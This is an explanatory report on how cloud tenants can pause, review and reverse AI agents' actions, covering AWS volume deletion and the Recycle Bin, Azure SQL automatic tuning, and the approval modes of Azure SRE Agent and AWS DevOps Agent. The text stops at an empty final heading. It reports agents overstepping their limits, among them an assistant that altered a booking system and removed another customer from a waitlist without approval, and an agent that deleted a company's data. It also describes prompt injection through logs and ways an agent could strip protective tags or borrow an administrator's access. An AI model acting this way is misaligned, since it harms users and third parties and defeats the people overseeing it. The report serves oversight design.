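# Customer control over AI agents in shared clouds: pausing, reviewing and reversing their actions

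## Tenants, agents and the three controls

In cloud computing, customers rent processing power, storage and software over a network from a company that runs the machines. Many customers share one platform, and each directs its own part through a web page or commands sent by a program. Some of those programs are now AI agents, in which an AI model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools or interfaces. An agent with the right credentials can create, reconfigure and delete a customer's servers while nobody is watching. Customer control over agents means that the customer can stop an agent, inspect what it did or is about to do, and undo the results.

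Governments already treat control over AI agents as a security problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to assume that they may behave unexpectedly. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance.

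### How a shared cloud works

The provider is the company that runs the platform. A tenant is one customer organisation on it, with its own isolated data, users and settings. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a provider that pools its machines and reassigns them among tenants as demand shifts, so a tenant generally doesn't know exactly where its data sit. The definition also requires self-service, which means a tenant can obtain server time or storage without dealing with anyone at the provider. Deletion is self-service too.

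Tenants share hardware, so they have to be isolated from one another. The US National Security Agency (NSA) assigns that job to the provider in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024). Isolation should stop one tenant's agent from reaching another tenant's data, but it doesn't protect a tenant from its own agent, which already operates inside the tenant's isolated environment.

The kind of service a tenant buys determines how much of the system it runs. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the tenant rents processing, storage and networks and installs its own operating systems and applications. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider runs the servers and operating systems, and the tenant supplies only its application. With software as a service (SaaS), such as web-based email, the tenant uses a finished application and controls little beyond some settings. A tenant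 that runs less of the system has fewer places to install its own ways to stop an agent or undo its actions, so it depends more on those the provider chose to build.

The control plane is the set of interfaces through which a tenant creates, changes and deletes cloud resources. The data plane gives access to what those resources hold. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* classifies creating a database as a control-plane operation and querying it as a data-plane operation. Safeguards on one plane may not apply to the other. Microsoft gives the example of a lock that prevents users from deleting a database but not from deleting its data through queries. An agent with access to both planes could therefore still delete all the data in a locked database.

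Every command also needs an identity. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls whoever makes a request a "principal", which may be a human user or a program (AWS, *Processing the request context*). Programs usually prove who they are with a token, a digital credential that lets them act on an account. A token's scope is the set of actions and resources it allows. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), describes the usual sequence. The user or program authenticates to a central service, which issues a signed token. The program presents the token to the server that holds the resource, and the server verifies it, applies the access policy and grants access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys. If an agent uses an employee's credentials instead, the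 platform treats it as that employee.

### One deletion, step by step

AWS rents out virtual disks, which it calls volumes. Suppose a tenant's agent, assigned to cut storage costs, concludes that one volume is surplus.

1. The agent composes the command. The request in AWS's *DeleteVolume* consists of the action's name, the volume's ID and authentication data, with no field for a reason. Before the command leaves, the software around the agent can hold it until a person approves, or an operator can halt the agent. If the volume is attached to a virtual machine, the agent must detach it first. That is a small brake, and an agent that holds both permissions can simply issue both commands.

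2. AWS authenticates the sender. Its access-control system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), matches the credentials to a principal that the account trusts.

3. IAM checks permission. The rules in AWS's *How IAM works* are short: IAM refuses every request by default, an explicit "allow" in a policy overrides the default, and a single explicit "deny" overrides any number of allows. So an administrator can pause the agent here by adding a deny rule for its identity, and can let it resume by taking the rule away. The method has a hole. AWS generally allows any request from an account's root credentials, the master login, so nobody should give those to an agent.

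4. AWS carries out the command and returns the value "true". The volume may stay in a "deleting" state for several minutes, but this is processing time and not a waiting period for second thoughts.

5. The data are gone, unless the tenant prepared for the loss. The tenant can still look up who sent the command, and in some cases can get the volume back.

The request has an optional setting called DryRun, which only tests whether the sender has permission. An agent that used it before every deletion would learn whether it was allowed to delete the volume, but not whether anyone needed the contents.

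Blocking an agent at the permission check can also take longer on some systems than on others. Galluzzo and Regenscheid distinguish systems that look up a session's current state on a central server from "stateless" ones, where the signed token itself contains everything the receiving server needs. Stateless systems handle large volumes of automated calls better, but they have what Galluzzo and Regenscheid call limited revocability. If the receiving server doesn't check with a central server whether a token has been revoked, an agent may keep working after an administrator withdraws its access, until the token expires.

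For years, AWS tenants recovered a deleted volume from a snapshot, a stored copy of its data at one moment, and lost whatever they had written since the last one. On 20 November 2025, AWS announced soft deletion as an alternative in *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025). The volume disappears from use at once, but AWS destroys it only after a waiting period, which the tenant can set at one to seven days (*How does Recycle Bin work?*). The tenant has to set a retention rule beforehand, either for a whole region or for volumes that carry a certain tag. AWS warns in *Considerations for Recycle Bin* that the deletion is permanent if no rule matches.

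The design of the AWS Recycle Bin makes some allowance for a deleter who shouldn't be trusted with the bin. According to *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* (AWS, 2026), nobody can empty it manually, and users have no permission over the volumes in it by default. When AWS launched the bin for snapshots, it described two levels of authority, with ordinary users who delete things and a separate administrator who controls retention and recovery. An agent fits naturally at the ordinary user level. But a tenant can undo this separation by granting permissions carelessly. Where protection depends on a tag, an agent with permission to edit tags could remove the tag and then permanently delete the volume.

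A tenant can search CloudTrail, AWS's log of commands, for calls that affected a volume. AWS also emits a "deleteVolume" event, but for a volume in the Recycle Bin it sends the event only when the volume leaves the bin to be permanently deleted. A tenant whose alarm depends on this event would learn of a mistaken deletion just after it became irreversible.

### Pause, review and reversal

A pause stops an agent, or its ability to act, in a way that allows it to resume. Halting the agent's process is one form and the deny rule is another. In a review, a person inspects an action either before it runs (approval) or afterwards (audit). Reversal returns the affected resources to an acceptable earlier state, or cancels out an action's effects. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends much the same controls: monitoring and interruption while a task runs, mandatory human approval at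 decision points, and auditing and reversibility afterwards.

Having one of these controls does not give a tenant any of the others. Suppose the storage agent has deleted forty volumes by the time an administrator notices and adds the deny rule. The rule prevents further deletions but does not restore the forty volumes. If the administrator instead restores them all from the Recycle Bin but forgets the rule, the agent still has its credentials and instructions, and may well delete them again on its next run. A pause can also do harm if it takes effect after the agent has detached a disk from a machine but before it has finished the job.

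The word "rollback" can cause the same confusion. The guidance recommends rollback mechanisms that return a system to known-good agent behaviour after it becomes unpredictable. This repairs the agent but does not restore the deleted volumes.

Review doesn't stop or repair anything by itself, but pausing and reversing often depend on it, since somebody has to notice the deletion within the seven days. Its value also depends on what the reviewer sees. A volume's ID alone gives a reviewer little basis for approving its deletion. Audits have a related weakness. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out the actions, so detection comes late.

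Restoring a system's earlier state also can't undo an external effect, which is a result outside the system that holds the undo record, such as a sent email or a bank transfer. An external effect can only be offset by a compensating action, such as a refund after a payment, and sometimes the agent can't take one. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal. The assistant could not reverse it, and switching the assistant off would not have restored the other customer's place.

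Approval therefore matters most where actions are hardest to reverse. The agencies recommend that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval where an error would cause serious harm, such as when deleting critical records. They add that designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

### Whose automation it is

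The storage agent belonged to the tenant. The tenant chose it, gave it credentials and could revoke them, so the tenant had all three controls, as far as the platform offered them.

A provider may also supply an agent to the tenant as part of the service. The tenant decides whether to switch it on and what it may access, but the provider wrote the software and decided whether it has an approval step, what it records and how quickly it stops.

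Providers also run their own automation to update and maintain the platform. The tenant didn't start it and usually can't turn it off. NSA notes that providers constantly update their environments, that a change could weaken the security of a service, and that the processes meant to prevent this are "not necessarily foolproof". A tenant may first learn of such a change from its effects.

The same undo feature can treat these cases differently. The Recycle Bin retains volumes and snapshots that AWS's own backup services delete, if they match a retention rule. It does not protect the volumes of managed instances, which are virtual machines that a service operates on the tenant's behalf. A tenant that tested recovery on machines it operates itself could wrongly expect it to work for managed instances.

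### The shared responsibility model

Cloud providers and customers have long divided their duties through a published shared responsibility model. According to NSA, the provider always secures the physical equipment. It also secures the operating system under PaaS, and both the operating system and the application under SaaS. The tenant generally remains responsible for its data and accounts and for deciding who gets access. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* likewise lists data, devices, accounts and identities as the customer's responsibility under every type of service. For SaaS, Galluzzo and Regenscheid split access control between the two parties, with the provider issuing and signing tokens and the customer writing the access policies and managing sessions. Both respond to incidents.

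NSA wrote its guidance because customers often assume that the provider does more than it does. It explains that cloud platforms are highly automated and "do what they're told" by customers, without human oversight on the provider's side. The provider is also not responsible for detecting when someone exploits a customer's mistake.

This makes the case of the forty volumes fairly clear. AWS authenticated the agent, checked the policies and carried out the command. The tenant had granted the permission, so the tenant bears the loss. There is a good case for that, because a provider can see that a request is valid but not what the tenant meant by it, and a provider that second-guessed valid requests would break the automation that customers pay for. The tenant also chose the agent and set its scope.

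The case has two weaknesses. First, a tenant can only use controls that exist. Before November 2025, tenants could not use the Recycle Bin to recover deleted AWS volumes, and volumes are still deleted permanently if the tenant sets no rule. Second, when the provider supplied the agent, it built both the software that issued the command and the platform that carried it out, so it has a much weaker defence in saying that it followed the customer's instructions.

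It can be unclear who is responsible for an authenticated command that no person intended. Such commands predate AI agents, and AWS had "a wayward script" in mind when it built the Recycle Bin. But somebody wrote the line of the script that did the damage, and an investigator can read it, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it goes. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance says that agents can misread ambiguous instructions, act differently on identical prompts and hand work to sub-agents that operators may not see, which makes it hard to trace an action to a cause. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but give no method for dividing it between tenant and provider.

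Standards bodies are still at an earlier stage. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper asking how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session that November on NIST's next steps. Better identity standards would help to establish which agent sent a command, but they would not settle who bears any loss it causes. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Cloud Security Alliance have tried to fill that gap with their own frameworks. The gap became a practical problem for the company PocketOS when an agent deleted its data on the cloud platform Railway.

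## Azure SQL Database: automatic tuning that checks and reverts itself

Since early 2016 Microsoft has offered automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database, which tenants rent as a platform service (PaaS). Automatic tuning changes a tenant's database to make it faster, measures the effect, and undoes changes that didn't help. The tenant has all three controls: they can switch tuning off, inspect its history and reverse its changes.

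Automatic tuning can create an index, drop one, or force a query back onto its last good plan when a newer plan turns out to be slower. Most of the changes concern indexes. An index is a sorted copy of some of a table's columns, which lets the database find matching rows without reading the whole table. A query plan is the tree of operations the database uses to answer a query, such as reading an index or matching rows from two tables. The database's query optimizer picks the plan it estimates will use the fewest resources.

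Microsoft attributes the tuning to AI and machine learning, but the system isn't an agent, because no model decides which steps to take. Every index change goes through the same cycle.

### The cycle

Das, Narasayya and colleagues (2020) describe a design for the cycle in *Database Index Determination and Validation*, a patent application that Microsoft filed in January 2019. Recommendations come from two sources. When the optimizer plans a query, it records any missing index that would have helped, and the service collects these records over time. A separate tool, the Database Engine Tuning Advisor, takes the recent queries that used the most resources and has the optimizer estimate how much each would use if a given index existed. At this stage the benefits are only estimates, and the service has not built any indexes. According to Microsoft, the service won't recommend an index that would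 push the database above 90% of its maximum size, or any index on a table larger than 10 GB.

The service then waits until the load on the processor, disks and transaction log is low. In a February 2019 test, *What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?*, the database consultant Brent Ozar kept a database fully loaded overnight with 20 simultaneous queries. Azure's web portal listed a new index as "Executing" for hours, but the index appeared only about half an hour after Ozar stopped the load.

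In the test, Ozar also captured the command that the service ran. The command first checks whether the tenant still has index creation switched on and ends with an error if not, so a tenant can cancel a waiting change by turning the option off. Microsoft warns that once the build has started, the service won't pause or cancel it, even if the load rises unexpectedly.

After the change, the service compares how queries perform with how they performed before. It takes the figures from Query Store, a history of query performance inside the database. The design in the patent application compares processor time, because elapsed time also depends on whatever else the database happens to be doing. It considers only queries that ran both before and after the change and whose plan changed because of it. The comparison is a Welch t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty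 in that difference:

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a query's average processor time, s the standard deviation and n the number of runs, before (1) and after (2) the change. Suppose a query averaged 40 milliseconds before and 44 after, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds both times. With 100 runs on each side, t is about 2.8, which is good evidence of a slowdown, but with nine runs on each side it is about 0.8, which could easily be chance.

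Microsoft says the service validates each change for 30 minutes to 72 hours, taking longer when the affected queries run less often. If it detects a slowdown at any point, it reverts the change immediately. It also reverts changes that bring no significant improvement. To revert a change, it drops the index it created or recreates the one it dropped.

Under the conservative setting in the patent application, a significant slowdown in any single statement that uses a large share of the database's resources can trigger a reversal, even if other queries improved. The alternative reverts a change only if its total effect on all queries is negative, so one query may stay slower because the others gained. The conservative setting makes sense for a provider that can't know which query the tenant cares about most. It doesn't guarantee that no query gets slower, though. In Ozar's test, the service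 approved two of three indexes within about six hours, and its report on one index showed two queries faster and one slower.

Tenants can inspect the history of changes for 21 days, in the portal or through a command-line tool. To keep a longer record, they have to set up an export.

### How often the service gets it wrong

Das, Grbic and colleagues described the service in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (2019), after it had been generally available for more than two years. By then it made recommendations for every database in Azure SQL Database and applied them automatically in a large fraction of those databases. They reported that performance had improved significantly in hundreds of thousands of databases.

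They also found that the service reverted around 11% of the indexes it created because queries had slowed down. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure. Microsoft's current documentation calls a regression an "unlikely case", but 11% is more than that phrase suggests. However, the figure dates from 2019, and the recommendations may have improved since.

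The errors start with the optimizer's estimates. Ding, Das and colleagues (2019), in *AI Meets AI*, sampled pairs of plans for the same query in which the optimizer estimated that the second plan would be more efficient. In about 20–30% of cases, the second plan actually used more processor time. Wu and colleagues traced most of the serious slowdowns to one mechanism, which begins when the optimizer underestimates how many rows an early step will produce. Looking up matches one row at a time is efficient for a few rows, and a new index makes it seem even more efficient. The optimizer switches to that method, the early step produces far more rows than expected, and the database performs a huge number of lookups.

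Their experiments also show that a provider looking only at the overall gain would miss tenants whose queries got slower. Tuning 724 queries from 14 workloads one by one cut total running time by 47%, from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 of the queries regressed. When the tuner instead added one index at a time, one real customer workload went from 8.73 hours to 13.32.

Both teams try to predict regressions so that fewer need repair. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on past executions and cut errors in picking the more efficient plan by up to a factor of five. Wu and colleagues search the proposed plan for the pattern that causes the bad lookups. Better prediction would reduce the number of reversals, but neither method catches every regression, so the service would still need to measure the result.

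### An index that sped up reading and slowed down loading

Virtual-DBA, a database consultancy, described one reversal from July 2025. Automatic tuning had added an index, sorted by record ID and time, to a table in a reporting database. Reports that look up records by those two columns could then find the right rows directly. But each time the database adds a row to a table, it must also add an entry to every index on that table, and this table received frequent bulk loads.

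The loading command ran 712 times while the index existed and did the extra work every time. The affected queries used 108% more resources, a little over double, and the load on the whole database rose by about 4%. The service removed the index the same day, about ten hours after creating it. (Virtual-DBA places the case on Azure SQL Managed Instance, a related product for which Microsoft doesn't offer automatic index tuning, so the product name is probably a slip.)

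The recommendation doesn't show how much an index will slow down writes. According to SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (April 2018), the service can't determine this until the index exists, so it measures the slowdown during validation.

The reversal worked well, but the change was hard to review. The service's report gave the percentages but didn't identify the query that had performed worse, and the field for the query's ID was missing from the underlying record. The consultants first guessed that the index was useful but needed compression, and planned to rebuild it that way by hand, which would probably have slowed the loading further. They found the real cause only by searching Query Store for resource-intensive commands on that table during those ten hours.

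Ozar had complained about the same gap six years earlier, and had also found that a trigger that logged index changes in the test database recorded nothing when the service created an index. A tenant that audits its database this way would record all of its own staff's index changes but miss Microsoft's, unless it also checked the tuning history.

### The tenant's switches, and the button that keeps the safety net

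Each of the three options has its own switch. According to Microsoft's *Monitor queries and improve workload performance with automatic tuning*, a tenant can set them for a server, which groups several databases, or for a single database. A database inherits its server's settings unless the tenant overrides them. With index creation switched off, the tenant still receives recommendations and can choose which to apply, so a tenant that wants a person to approve each new index can leave that option off.

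The service sometimes turns off automatic tuning when Query Store is full, read-only or not running, and the portal may then show it as "Disabled by the system". This is sensible, because without Query Store's records the service couldn't check whether a change had helped.

A tenant can apply a recommendation in two ways. If it clicks "Apply" or uses the management interface, the service validates the change and can reverse it automatically, as it does with its own changes, according to SQLPerformance. The tenant can also copy the command and run it in T-SQL, Microsoft's version of the SQL database language, but Microsoft warns that the service then neither validates nor reverses the change. The recommendation disappears from the list after another 24 to 48 hours, but the index remains.

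Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but the design suggests a reason. In the patent application, a control-plane service starts each index change, tracks its progress and then arranges validation. A command that an administrator types goes directly to the database, so the control plane has no job to track. The command that Ozar captured marks the new index as auto-created, but the script that the portal offers for copying omits this mark. An index built from the script therefore looks like any other index the tenant made, and the index-creation option doesn't drop those.

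The service is right to leave a tenant's own indexes alone, but this means a careful administrator who reads the script and runs it personally gets less protection than a colleague who clicks the button. The consultants in the loading case were about to make this mistake. If they had rebuilt the index by hand, the service would not have removed it a second time.

### Who agreed to it

Tenants originally had to opt in to automatic tuning. In late 2017 Microsoft decided to turn it on by default, and the rollout began on 15 January 2018. Visual Studio Magazine's *AI-Based Automatic Tuning Is New Default for Azure SQL Database* (2017) listed creating and dropping indexes among the feature's actions. Microsoft promised to email subscription owners two weeks before the change reached them. Tenants that had already chosen their own settings kept them, and everyone else would inherit "Azure defaults",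 with automatic tuning on. Microsoft argued that the feature had proven its value, saved customers money and didn't disturb their workloads.

Two years later, Microsoft scaled back the defaults. *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020) announced that from March 2020 plan correction would be on by default, and index creation and removal would be off. Microsoft gave no reason beyond "optimal database performance". Those are still the defaults in Azure SQL Database, but SQL databases in Microsoft's Fabric data platform have automatic index creation on by default. *Stop defragmenting and start living* (Furman, 2026) announced a newer feature that compacts indexes in the background and is opt-in during its public preview.

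A reasonable argument for turning such a feature on by default is that many tenants have no database administrator. These tenants would gain the most from automatic indexing and are the least likely to find the setting. The risk to them is also small if the service reverts its mistakes within three days.

But an unanswered email is weak evidence of consent, especially when it goes to the subscription owner, who may not be the person who runs the database. Some tenants also object for reasons unrelated to speed. In the comments under Ozar's test, administrators describe companies that require formal approval for every change to a production database, and software vendors who might refuse support if unfamiliar indexes appear. Others use deployment systems that delete any index missing from the official source code, so each release would remove the indexes the service had added. Automatic validation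 measures only performance, so it would pass a change that caused all of these problems.

The 2020 defaults make a reasonable distinction between plan correction and index creation, whatever Microsoft's motive. Plan correction changes how the database runs a query but leaves the tenant's tables and indexes as they were. Creating an index changes the tenant's database in a way that may cause problems for other people and programs, so it seems right to ask the tenant first.

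Inheritance is also a problem, because a tenant that leaves its settings on "inherit" has in effect agreed to whatever default Microsoft chooses next. Microsoft explains that a system view shows whether each option is on, off or inherited, so tenants can check. A tenant with a firm preference should set the option explicitly, even if it matches today's default.

The switches also don't cover the whole system. The patent application describes testing recommendations safely by copying a customer's database to another server, sending the copy the same traffic as the original, and trying out indexes there. The copy stays within the same compliance boundary, may be invisible to the customer, and can fail without affecting the original. This protects the live database better than any reversal could, but it also means running experiments on a copy of the customer's data. The documented tuning options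 govern changes to the live database and don't mention such copies.

### Why undo is easy here, and where it gets harder

Automatic reversal works in Azure SQL Database partly because index changes are unusually easy to check and undo. An index contains only data that the table also holds, so the database can rebuild any index that is dropped. Success is easy to measure because the goal is to use fewer resources, and the database already records how much each query uses. The only effect outside the database is that users may wait longer while a bad index is in place, and that time can't be recovered. Researchers trying to build a general undo for AI agents can't count on any of these conditions.

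Checking changes is slow even in this favorable setting. *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (2026) describes an experiment that built indexes proposed by the language model GPT-5 and by Microsoft's tuning advisor, then timed the queries. This validation often took significantly longer than producing the recommendations, largely because of the time needed to build the indexes, which a faster model would not reduce.

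Dropping an index is harder to undo safely than creating one. Microsoft's service drops duplicate indexes and indexes that no query has used for 90 days. If a tenant has an index that is used only for its annual accounts, the service could drop it in April. Validation would find no slowdown, because the query that needs the index doesn't run within 72 hours. The change would disappear from the standard history after 21 days. The following January, the accounts would take hours longer than usual, with nothing in the portal to explain why. The patent application describes this difficulty and a worse one, which is that queries that refer to a dropped index by name fail altogether.

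Microsoft has added safeguards to automatic index removal. The service never drops an index that enforces uniqueness, can disable removal when queries name specific indexes, and drops only duplicate indexes in the Premium and Business Critical tiers. Removal is also off by default, which is probably the most useful safeguard because, according to SQLPerformance, in 2018 there were twice as many recommendations to drop an index as to create one. A tenant that turns removal on should keep its own copy of every index definition for at least as long as the interval between runs of its least frequent important query.

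## Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent: approval before an agent changes the cloud

Azure SQL Database can correct a bad index by itself because it can measure the damage and rebuild an index it dropped. An agent that repairs live systems often can't measure the damage or undo it. A restart cuts off whoever was using the service, and a wrong network change may break something that nobody is measuring. Microsoft and AWS both supply tenants with such an agent, and the main safeguard they offer is requiring a person's approval before a repair runs.

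Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. AWS (2026) released its DevOps Agent for general use on 31 March and renamed it Ops Agent between late November and 4 December. Both companies revise their agents every few weeks, so rules that applied in spring may have changed.

### What each agent may do alone

For its first months, the AWS agent could only investigate. AWS stated in June 2026 that the agent's tools couldn't change a tenant's resources, except by opening tickets and support cases. On 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions", operations that a user explicitly asks it to perform. Read-only actions are on by default. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default, and even after a tenant turns them on, a person has to approve each change. As of 5 December,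 AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

In July 2025, Microsoft told users that any action Azure SRE Agent took on their behalf required their approval. Microsoft has since relaxed that rule. As of October 2026, its *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent looks things up freely but asks before it runs a command that changes Azure infrastructure. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards.

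Microsoft has also changed the defaults. A tenant writes a "response plan" to tell the agent how to handle a type of incident. In March 2026, according to an earlier version of Microsoft's *Run modes*, new plans started in Review, and no plan could give the agent more autonomy than its global mode allowed. By mid-June, according to the next version, new plans started in Autonomous, and the global mode applied only to plans with no mode of their own. Both of the June rules were still in place in October.

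Microsoft's defaults are confusing. It calls Review the default for new agents and recommends it for production incidents, but a new response plan is set to Autonomous unless the tenant changes the mode. Scheduled tasks also run in their own configured mode, so switching the global mode back to Review apparently doesn't restrict existing tasks.

The agent's permissions also limit what it can do. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, as of June 2026 a new agent has only read access, so it can't restart a server even under an Autonomous plan. But a tenant that grants write access because it expects to approve every repair has removed this limit, and may not know that the agent can act without approval.

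Microsoft's agent never runs "delete" or "remove" commands and sends the user to the Azure portal instead. AWS's agent won't delete servers, databases or storage even if an operator approves, according to AWS documentation found by Takayama, a developer who tested the agent in August. Either ban would have saved the forty volumes in the earlier storage agent example. Neither ban covers every destructive change, though, since an update can overwrite a setting that nobody wrote down.

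The two companies differ more over access rights. AWS's agent won't change the boundaries on its own permissions. It also won't give a role to a server it creates, because it could then act through that server. Microsoft lists creating a role assignment, which gives someone access to a resource, among the commands its agent can run with approval.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Azure SRE Agent has a managed identity, which is an account that Azure maintains for a program. The agent first tries each command with that identity. If Azure denies the command, the agent asks an administrator to let it use their access, and the button on the request changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions". The result shows which administrator gave the agent access.

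That is more open than running an agent on an employee's credentials all the time, but it weakens the tenant's main limit on the agent. A tenant that gave the agent a narrow role presumably did so deliberately, yet a tired administrator can bypass that role with one click. The scope in Microsoft's example is the address of Azure's whole control plane. Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can lend access or approve actions, so a tenant should choose carefully who holds it.

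The tenant registers a role that sets the agent's maximum permissions. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials with a "session policy" that covers only the approved operation and resources. AWS allows a request only if both permit it. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, explained that an agent approved to change one firewall rule can therefore do nothing else in that session, however broad its role.

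AWS's ready-made policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits almost everything apart from identity and credential services. The session policy makes this tolerable, but AWS writes that policy, and the tenant controls only the role. In its June division of duties, AWS also made tenants responsible for scoping the agent's roles properly, which a tenant that accepts the ready-made policy has not really done. AWS took responsibility for securing the agent's built-in tools, its infrastructure and the data it retrieves. Neither list of duties mentioned a wrong diagnosis that a tenant's operator approves in good faith.

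### One fault, from alert to repair

Microsoft illustrates its agent with a made-up incident. At 3:47 a.m. the paging service PagerDuty reports high memory use on a web service called prod-api. The agent acknowledges the incident in PagerDuty, then finds that memory use has climbed for about two hours to 94% and that nobody has deployed new code recently. It also finds, in its notes on past incidents, that a restart resolved a similar problem in January. It posts this evidence and proposes restarting the service, with buttons to approve or deny.

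An administrator presses "Approve". The agent restarts prod-api, sees memory fall to 42% and marks the incident as resolved.

The approver in this example gets decent evidence but no warning about downtime. Microsoft's example in *Run Modes* includes a warning that a restart may interrupt the service for 30 to 60 seconds, but the only reason it gives for the restart is high memory use. A good request would include both the evidence and the warning, along with a note that a restart empties the memory without fixing whatever filled it. The January incident supports a restart as a quick remedy, but it also suggests that nobody found the cause last time.

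As of December, AWS says the person approving a change sees the exact operation, the target resource and the steps for rolling the change back. The rollback steps are an improvement because they make the approver consider, before the change is made, whether it can be undone.

Takayama tried the AWS agent on two faults in a demonstration application. For the first, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let traffic reach the database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan, but it couldn't run the command to restore the rule. Although the role allowed the operation, it wasn't on AWS's list of operations that directed actions support. The second fault was a missing network route to a gateway. The agent asked for approval and, after Takayama gave it, created the route, and the application recovered.

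The list limits the damage a bad approval can do, but an engineer who approves a plan at 4 a.m. could be surprised to have to carry it out by hand, so it's worth rehearsing the likely repairs.

Both products record what the agent does. Azure logs the agent's identity, the exact operation, its time and result, and the diagnosis behind it. Microsoft also promises a record of who triggered each action, but its list of logged fields has no entry for the approver, so tenants should check that they can find the approver's name. AWS attributes every approval and action to the approving operator in CloudTrail. As of June, AWS also kept a journal of each step in the agent's reasoning. The agent couldn't alter this journal, so an attacker who manipulated it through prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as a log entry) couldn't make it erase the record.

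### While the request waits

When the AWS agent needs approval, it pauses mid-run. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes the reply that resumes the run, which contains an identifier for the paused run and one of two values, APPROVED or REJECTED. Neither *ApprovalAction* nor Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives a time after which an approval request expires.

If nobody answers, the agent changes nothing and prod-api keeps running out of memory. The acknowledgement could make this worse, because acknowledging an incident in PagerDuty normally stops it from escalating to the next person on the rota. An agent that acknowledges the alert and then waits for a sleeping administrator may have prevented the page that would have woken someone else. A tenant that uses Review mode at night should make sure that the approval request itself pages a person.

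Now suppose the administrator wakes at 7:30 and sees the request, which shows evidence from before 4:00. A colleague deployed a fix at 6:00, memory is back to normal, and customers have started to log in. Restarting the service would no longer help, and it would interrupt far more people than it would have at night.

The checks that Microsoft lists before a command runs cover permissions, locks on the resource and the format of the subscription's ID. None of these would detect that memory was already normal before the restart, and the check afterwards would find normal memory and report success. AWS says its agent checks that each action is safe to apply before running it, which is the right idea, but AWS doesn't explain what the agent compares. The session policy doesn't help either, because it limits which operation may run and on what, but not under which conditions. In principle, the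 remedy is fairly simple. Approvals should expire, and the agent should repeat the measurements when someone approves the action.

Denying a request stops one action but leaves the agent running. To pause changes on AWS, a tenant can turn off agent actions or narrow the role, and any operation the role no longer permits will fail even if someone approves it. Since 31 August, users have also been able to redirect a running investigation by sending it a message. On Azure, a tenant can withdraw the managed identity's write access, although an administrator could still let the agent use their own. A read-only lock on a resource is a stronger control because it prevents the agent from modifying that resource in either mode. These measures cover one agent or one resource, but Microsoft has separate controls for stopping agents across a whole tenant.

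### Approval graded by risk

AWS's Well-Architected Agentic AI Lens offers design advice for people who build their own agents. In one part of it, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent without limits. AWS recommends focusing people's attention where their judgement could change the outcome.

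As a baseline, the agent can read without approval. Low-risk changes need approval from one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. The level of approval depends on the operation, its target and circumstances such as the time of day, the number of recent requests or signs of unusual activity. AWS wants fixed rules to set this level, because a language model that reads the same hostile text as the agent could be manipulated into classifying a dangerous request as harmless.

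Reviewers should see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. Requests should have a time limit, after which the system sends them to another reviewer and finally defaults to something safe, usually blocking the action. Blocking prevents the action from causing harm, but it doesn't restore a web service that is already down.

AWS also allows standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching actions run without further approval. It says each one should be tied to a specific command, parameter or resource, and tells builders never to approve a whole type of operation without such limits. In *ApprovalAction*, AWS gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example button labels, but doesn't define how much broader the second one is. A tired operator may choose "Approve Broader" just to get fewer approval requests.

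Azure's Review mode fits this scheme badly in one respect, because it requires approval for a restart but not for emails or posts to Microsoft Teams. An email to a customer is an external effect that nobody can take back, while a restart is usually over in a minute. Some of this is practical, since the agent has to post a message to ask for approval, but a message to the tenant's own engineers carries much less risk than one to its customers. Microsoft provides "tool access policies" that allow, block or require approval for individual tools, and these override the run mode. A tenant that wants to check outgoing emails has to set one up. Microsoft offers similar approval policies for AWS and Google Cloud accounts that a tenant connects to the agent.

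### Do people read what they approve?

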